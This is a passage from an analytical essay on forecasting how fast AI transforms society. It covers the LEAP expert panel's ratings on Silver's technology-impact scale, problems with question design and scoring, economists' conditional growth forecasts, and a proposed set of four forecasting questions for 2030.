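The largest attempt to place AI on Silver's scale comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. About once a month, the institute asks the same people five or six questions about AI, and it plans to continue for at least three years (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The first three surveys included 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. They also included about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

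Sarma and colleagues point out that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. But the panel isn't a random sample. Experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, made up 28% of those who responded and 14% of those invited. People who worked at leading AI companies made up 8% of those who responded and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues adjusted for both differences and found the main results hardly changed.

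For the question on Silver's scale, panellists divide 100% across levels 5 to 10 according to how much impact they expect AI to have had by the end of 2040. LEAP normally rewards accuracy, but it will never score this question, which it calls "inherently subjective". Instead, it offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the latest answers, from April and May 2026:

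| | Level 7 or below | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30% | 35% | 24% | 11% |
| Superforecasters | 34.5% | 34% | 23% | 8.5% |

Experts considered level 8 the most likely. But LEAP gives agriculture and the Industrial Revolution as examples of level 9, so adding the last two columns gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI, in the usual sense, by 2040.

When LEAP first asked this question in the summer of 2025, experts gave a 63% chance of level 8 or above and a 32% chance of level 9 or above. By spring 2026 these had risen to 70% and 35%. Some of the rise could come from changes in who answered, so the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times are a better guide. The table shows the average level they expected, along with the public's.

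| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

If each level is ten times as powerful as the one below, a rise of 0.20 means about 60% more impact, and a rise of 0.39 means about two and a half times as much. Among participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, level 7 had been the most common choice in 2025, but level 8 replaced it.

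An average level also hides how much depends on the top of the scale. With level 8 as the unit again, the impact that experts expect from levels 8, 9 and 10 is

0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 = 13.75

The lower levels add almost nothing to the expected impact, which corresponds to level 9.1, one level above the average level. Level 10 provides 80% of the expected impact, although experts gave that level only an 11% chance.

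Panellists who gave high grades often argued that AI is unlike any earlier technology because it will eventually surpass human intelligence. Those who gave low grades mostly expected bottlenecks. One compared the economy to global shipping, where a blockage in the Suez Canal would cost far more if there were far more ships. Speeding up some processes with AI would likewise make the remaining slow ones more costly.

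Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine AI that reaches level 9 and then stops, since AI that powerful would probably help people build something smarter than themselves. But the experts gave level 9 more than twice the probability of level 10. They may have thought that 2040 was too soon for level 10. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this around 2050 if it happened at all.

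### Disputed grades

Silver puts blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, at level 7 and the microwave oven at level 6, which Mowshowitz thinks is absurd. In polls he ran online, blockchain lost heavily to several level 6 inventions, and microwaves lost to inventions from level 7. He moved blockchain down to a low 6 at best and suggested that credit cards might deserve an 8. Moving a technology by one level changes its estimated impact by a factor of about ten.

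These disputes are hard to settle because a technology's effect on society, unlike the energy of an earthquake, has no unit in which to measure a factor of ten. People in one of Mowshowitz's polls ranked electricity above the internet, but the ranking doesn't show whether they consider it twice or ten times as important.

Mowshowitz also tried ranking technologies by their monetary value. He cites an estimate by the AI model Claude that microwaves have saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, and compares it with the $2 trillion total market value of cryptocurrencies. On those figures, the microwave belongs about a third of a level above blockchain. The comparison is weak because it measures microwaves by their benefit to users and cryptocurrencies by the price investors set.

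A factor of ten also seems too small between some levels. By Silver's rules, a hundred inventions like the Post-it note matter as much as one at the bottom of level 8. Even if electricity scored 8.9, about 800 such inventions would equal it, yet hardly anyone would give up electricity to keep them. If the true factor between these levels is much larger, the highest levels contribute far more than an equal share. As a possible remedy, Mowshowitz suggests squeezing the lower levels together to leave more room at the top.

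The term "net impact" in LEAP's question is also ambiguous, because harm could be subtracted from benefit or added to it. Silver's grade for nuclear weapons makes sense only if harm adds to the total.

People also disagree about whether to grade what a technology has already done or what it will eventually do. When Silver's book came out, Mowshowitz thought AI was certain to reach level 8 even without major improvements, because people had barely begun to use the models they had. He granted that AI had not yet mattered as much as the inventions at level 7. In LEAP's first survey, some panellists argued that AI had already reached level 7 or even 8, while others saw it as a 5 or 6. By Silver's rules, levels 5 and 8 differ by a factor of a thousand.

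### What a level by 2040 leaves out

A grade for 2040 gives some idea of average speed. By the end of that year, ChatGPT will have been available for 18 years. In 1900, 18 years after electricity first went on sale, most of its effects on factories were still two decades away. So anyone who expects generative AI to match electricity's full impact by 2040 expects it to change society faster than electricity did.

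But the grade doesn't show when the change happens. Suppose AI is at level 7 at the end of 2026 and reaches level 9 at the end of 2040. Its impact could grow by 39% a year throughout, doubling about every two years. It could also stay at level 7 until the end of 2038 and then grow tenfold in each of the last two years. Both paths get the same grade, but a government has 14 years to adapt on the first and two on the second.

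A forecast for a fixed date also doesn't separate the size of AI's impact from its timing. The experts' average may have risen by 0.20 because they now expect AI to have a larger impact eventually, or because they expect the same impact sooner. LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 address pace more directly, but they describe what AI can do, regardless of how widely people use it.

To time a takeoff, forecasters would do better to ask when AI will pass each level. The years between levels 8 and 10, for example, would measure how long society takes to go from a change like electricity to the start of a new epoch. They would first need a way to agree that AI had passed a level, and in 2025 they couldn't agree whether it had passed level 6.

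## Turning the distinction into forecasting questions

Experts couldn't agree on AI's level partly because nobody had settled what would count as evidence. Forecasters try to settle this before they start. A usable question specifies a quantity or event, a date, a source for the answer, and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for judging the result.

The claim "AI will soon transform driving" has none of these. LEAP instead asked its panel what percentage of American ride-hailing trips would use autonomous vehicles of at least SAE Level 4 in 2027 and 2030. A Level 4 car needs no human driver, but may work only in certain places or conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explains that he first examined the question's exact terms. SAE, the engineering association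 that defines the levels, could change what Level 4 means. The institute's starting figure, 0.27% of trips in late 2024, covered only Waymo, which reports its data openly, and other companies might not.

Mayland then assumed that the share would double every year. That gives 0.27% × 2<sup>3</sup>, or about 2.2%, for 2027 and 0.27% × 2<sup>6</sup>, or about 17.3%, for 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland guesses that he gave more weight to regulations and physical barriers, while others expected autonomous driving to spread about as fast as AI improves. If he is right, even forecasts of adoption can partly reflect expectations about invention.

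### Milestones, statistics and panels

A milestone question is about whether or when a particular event will happen. For example, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a question on how many months will pass between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. Milestones are easy to picture and suit the count measure. But forecasters may learn nothing for years until the event suddenly happens, and the answer depends heavily on how the event is defined.

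Forecasters can check a statistic, such as the share of ride-hailing trips, every year to see whether they are on track. Another Metaculus question is whether, if human-level AI arrives, world output will grow by at least 30% in any of the next 15 years. LEAP has also asked about hiring at the 15 top technology companies, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. People with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires in 2019 and 2023, but 7% when LEAP asked in late 2025. The median expert expects 7.8% in 2040. Even if that forecast comes true, it won't show whether AI kept the figure low. Panellists' own explanations ranged from AI to the state of the economy.

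When no event or statistic fits, the question writer can have a panel decide the answer later. This works for broad questions, such as whether AI progress has been rapid, but forecasters then have to predict how the panel will judge events as well as the events themselves.

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers one of the most relevant takeoff questions, but without any of these ways to settle it. It asked them to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point, and to give the probability that global technological improvement would speed up dramatically as a result, for example by a factor of ten, within two years and within thirty years of its arrival. In the 2022 survey the median answers were 20% and 80%, which suggests that most researchers expected a large acceleration but not an immediate one. The question is close to Cotra's research speed-up, but the tenfold increase is only an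 example, and no source is specified for measuring it. One researcher may have imagined ten times as many patents and another battery prices falling ten times as fast, so neither forecast can be proved wrong.

### A milestone that arrived early

In its second survey, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The median expert gave AI a 20.4% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

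AI solved two of the problems in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps are valid.

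Neither result counts yet under LEAP's rules, which treat a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The institute requires that the solution be published in a qualifying outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians generally accept it. Even if both solutions had been published this way on the day they were announced, the institute could not recognise them before autumn 2028. The question for 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no". Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and gave 2027 a 2% chance.

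Recognition of the Riemann proof may take much longer. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A journal seems very unlikely to print it. The Clay Institute took seven years from publication to announce that the proof of the Poincaré conjecture met the prize conditions, even though that proof was conventional. The same delay would put recognition of the Riemann proof in 2033 at the earliest.

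To meet LEAP's test for "substantially assist", five mathematicians in the field would have to agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The Riemann proof is clearly important, and no person could have written it alone. Its originality is harder to judge while nobody understands how it works.

These details affect who looks like a good forecaster. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

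score = (probability − outcome)<sup>2</sup>

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For 2030, Mayland gave 40%, twice the median expert's forecast.

| Forecast for 2030 | Score if Clay recognises a solution by the end of 2030 | Score if it takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Median expert, 20.4% | 0.63 | 0.04 |

Mayland was closer to the truth about AI, but if the Clay Institute waits until 2031, the median expert will get the better score.

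Other versions of the question could resolve differently. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. In June 2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof may not qualify, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude. The Navier–Stokes solution is more likely to qualify, because OpenAI's agents worked largely by themselves.

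The Metaculus user isinlor (2020) wrote a simpler question, on whether AI will solve the next Millennium Prize Problem. Ten months before OpenAI's announcement, the site's users gave this a 38% chance. But people can dispute even whether AI solved a problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had already made significant progress on Navier–Stokes with the help of language models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their drafts, and OpenAI said his recent prompts could not have influenced its system. The answer matters little for LEAP's question, because AI helped substantially on either account, but it could matter a great deal for a question about AI working independently.

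Neither solution is evidence of social change. OpenAI found a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations break down, but Smithsonian magazine notes that this can't happen in a real fluid, which is made of atoms. Engineers can keep designing aircraft with the same equations. Romero writes that the Riemann proof changes everything and that mathematicians are watching their field die. That is a forecast about an institution, and it needs its own question, such as how many people will start doctorates in mathematics in 2030.

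The two solutions do show that LEAP's experts underestimated AI's abilities, and there are other examples. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as a reader of the institute's report pointed out, there were only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. In any case, a forecaster who underestimates AI's abilities can still correctly predict, or even overestimate, how quickly people will use it.

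### A belief of 23% and an answer of 36%

LEAP's first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. With "rapid" progress, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, writes prize-winning novels and does years of research in days. With "slow" progress, it is a capable assistant, and "moderate" progress lies in between. LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would later choose each description as the best match for the world in 2030. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid". The institute first reported this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

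The blogger titotal explains why that was wrong in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks that if progress is rapid, there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. If progress isn't rapid, the panel still has a 20% chance of making that choice by mistake. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

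0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

So an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should give a panel verdict of "rapid" a 36% chance. The second figure is higher partly because the expert thinks the panel leans towards "rapid". But even if the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong either way, the chance of a "rapid" verdict would still be 28%, because when an event is unlikely, there are more chances to report it falsely than to miss it.

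LEAP's actual question was different again, because it was about a share of panellists. In titotal's example the panel has 57 members, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 11 would choose it otherwise. (The post has 13 at one point, but its results require 11.) The best answer now depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the square of the error, which makes the average the best answer:

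0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20 panellists, or 35%

If LEAP penalised the plain size of the error, the best answer would be the more likely of the two outcomes, 11 panellists or about 20%.

By the same calculation in reverse, an expert who had these expectations of the panel and answered 23% would put the probability of rapid progress at only about 6%. But an expert who misread the question as asking for that probability would put it at 23%. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted to misreading it. Since nobody knows how many others did, the published average can't be converted into a probability of rapid progress.

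The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended asking experts to predict the panel's votes. They argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so a direct question would have no agreed answer to score, whereas the votes can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that even a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict what everyone else will say. He also pointed out that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so this question has little effect on them.

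It is useful to be able to score answers, but a single number mixes what panellists think about AI with what they think about each other. titotal suggests asking for the probability of each scenario directly and adding separate questions about the panel, which the institute could score. This design seems better. LEAP already leaves its question about Silver's scale unscored, and it could have left the scenario question unscored too.

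Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, had initially objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that the "slow" scenario was already fast. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard considered this AGI or close to it, and thought it had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by 2030. Panellists who expected less progress had no lower option, and the wording may have led others to raise their estimates.

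A co-author of the report replied that "best match" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought this scenario had already come true. Bouchard wasn't satisfied, because wording can change answers enormously. In an earlier survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

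Bouchard's estimate of the level of progress already looks far too low in at least one field. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but in 2026 it solved two of the hardest in mathematics. A lasting weakness of the question is that the scenario also covers robots, which can progress separately. If AI is brilliant at mathematics in 2030 but robots are clumsy with dishes, panellists will have to decide which matters more.

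### What economists expect from rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses similar scenarios to connect AI's abilities with their effects. Its survey asked people to forecast American growth overall, and then to forecast it assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The table shows median forecasts of annual growth.

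| Group | People | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 52 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 401 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and moderate progress 47%, so most of them expected much better AI and an economy that grows about as fast as before. Even with rapid progress, output growing at 3.5% a year would take 20 years to double. Economists' median estimate was that the top 10% of outcomes in that case start at 7% growth, which would still take about ten years to double output. By Christiano's test, the typical economist expects no takeoff by 2050, even if AI can do most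 things better than people by 2030.

Their main reason was the time it takes for technologies to spread and pay off, as with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the years needed to build power plants and data centres. The forecasters who expected the most growth often relied on scientific breakthroughs. Some of them doubted that American output would remain a useful measure, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. It isn't clear, for example, whether an economy in outer space would count.

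Because the forecasts are conditional, Karger and colleagues could calculate how much economists disagree about AI itself and how much about its effects. They combined all the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 and split the variance, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread, into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
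| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty within each person's own forecast. About 98% of the disagreement between people is about AI's effects, and 2% is about its abilities. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded in 2025 that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

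Economists disagree about AI progress despite the 0.3%. The middle half of them put the probability of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%. But in their median forecasts, rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, so a 13-point difference in its probability changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. Growth forecasts that assumed moderate progress differed by much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.2% to 3.0%.

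If these economists had expected growth of 30% under rapid progress, the same 13-point difference would have changed their overall forecasts by almost four points, so disagreement about AI's abilities would have mattered a great deal. The study is therefore good evidence about economists who expect modest effects, but weaker evidence about their disagreement with people who expect explosive growth. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% a year when they combined the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate.

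The scenarios also blur the distinction. "Rapid" covers both AI that barely meets the description and AI far beyond it. If one economist imagines the first and another the second, any difference between their forecasts counts as a disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it had little influence because people's written explanations described similar kinds of AI. Their sample is also small, at 121 of the 4,866 experts they contacted (about 2.5%), although weighting the economists by experience and region barely changed the results.

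### Four questions for the end of 2030

To find out whether inventions and social change are moving at the same speed, forecasters could ask about both for the same date. One possible set of questions follows, with a threshold for calling each answer fast.

| Subject | Question | Fast if at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | How many years of progress, at the average pace of 2006–2025, will the median of ten physical technologies make during 2029 and 2030? | 10 years | Best laboratory results, for a list of technologies fixed in January 2027 |
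| Adoption | What share of American work hours will generative AI assist in the last quarter of 2030? | 50% | The quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming |
| Output | How much higher will world output be in 2030 than in 2026, after inflation? | 50% | World Bank |
| Institutions | How many of 28 listed legal changes will the G7 countries make from 2027 to 2030? | 7 | A panel of five lawyers |

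Making ten years of progress in two years is a fivefold speed-up in research. The question about inventions covers physical technologies, such as batteries and solar cells, because AI has already sped up parts of software and mathematics. It uses laboratory results so that higher sales don't count as invention. Records tend to come in jumps, so the question takes the median of ten technologies over two years to reduce the effect of one lucky result.

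Estimates of AI adoption in late 2024 range from 1% to 5% of work hours. Economists in the study by Karger and colleagues expected about 10% in 2030, or 24% with rapid AI progress, so 50% would surprise nearly all of them. World output usually grows 3% a year, or about 13% over four years. A 50% increase in that time would require growth of nearly 11% a year.

The 28 legal changes are four for each of the seven countries:

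- a regular income for every adult, whether or not they work
- a standard working week of 32 hours or less
- a tax on AI or computing that raises at least a tenth of national revenue
- courts in which AI decides some cases without a judge

A change counts only if the country hadn't already made it by the start of 2027. This is the weakest of the four questions, because parliaments could respond to AI in ways that aren't on the list. The thresholds are as arbitrary as Davidson's threshold of 20% of tasks, but fixing them now stops anyone from moving them later.

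There are 16 possible combinations of answers. These seven are the easiest to interpret:

| Inventions | Adoption | Output | Institutions | What would be happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | Slow | Slow | Discoveries pile up before people can use them |
| Fast | Fast | Slow | Slow | People use AI but have not yet reorganised their work, as with early electric motors |
| Fast | Fast | Fast | Slow | The economy has changed and the law has not, which is Ogburn's cultural lag |
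| Slow | Fast | Fast | Slow | People are getting far more out of existing inventions |
| Slow | Slow | Slow | Fast | Parliaments are acting on what they expect AI to do |
| Fast | Fast | Fast | Fast | Takeoff is fast on every measure |
| Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Takeoff is slow on every measure, or has not begun |

Somebody who counts inventions would call the first row a fast takeoff and the fourth row a slow one. Somebody who measures social change would give them the opposite labels.

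Applying Christiano's definition requires output figures for each year. If output grew by 19% a year from 2026 to 2030, it would double in four years without doubling in any single year, so takeoff would be slow. If it grew by 3% a year until 2029 and then doubled by 2030, it would also more than double over the four years, but takeoff would be fast because the one-year doubling would have begun before any four-year doubling had finished. Both cases count as fast in the table. A 60% rise over the four years would also count as fast there, but Christiano's test would normally have no result yet.

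Separate probabilities for the four answers don't show how likely each combination is. Suppose a forecaster gives fast invention a 30% chance and fast output growth a 10% chance. The probability of fast invention with slow output growth could be anywhere from 20% to 30%. To narrow this down, the forecaster can also estimate how likely fast output growth is if invention is fast. If that estimate is 25%, there is a 7.5% chance that both are fast and a 22.5% chance that only invention is.
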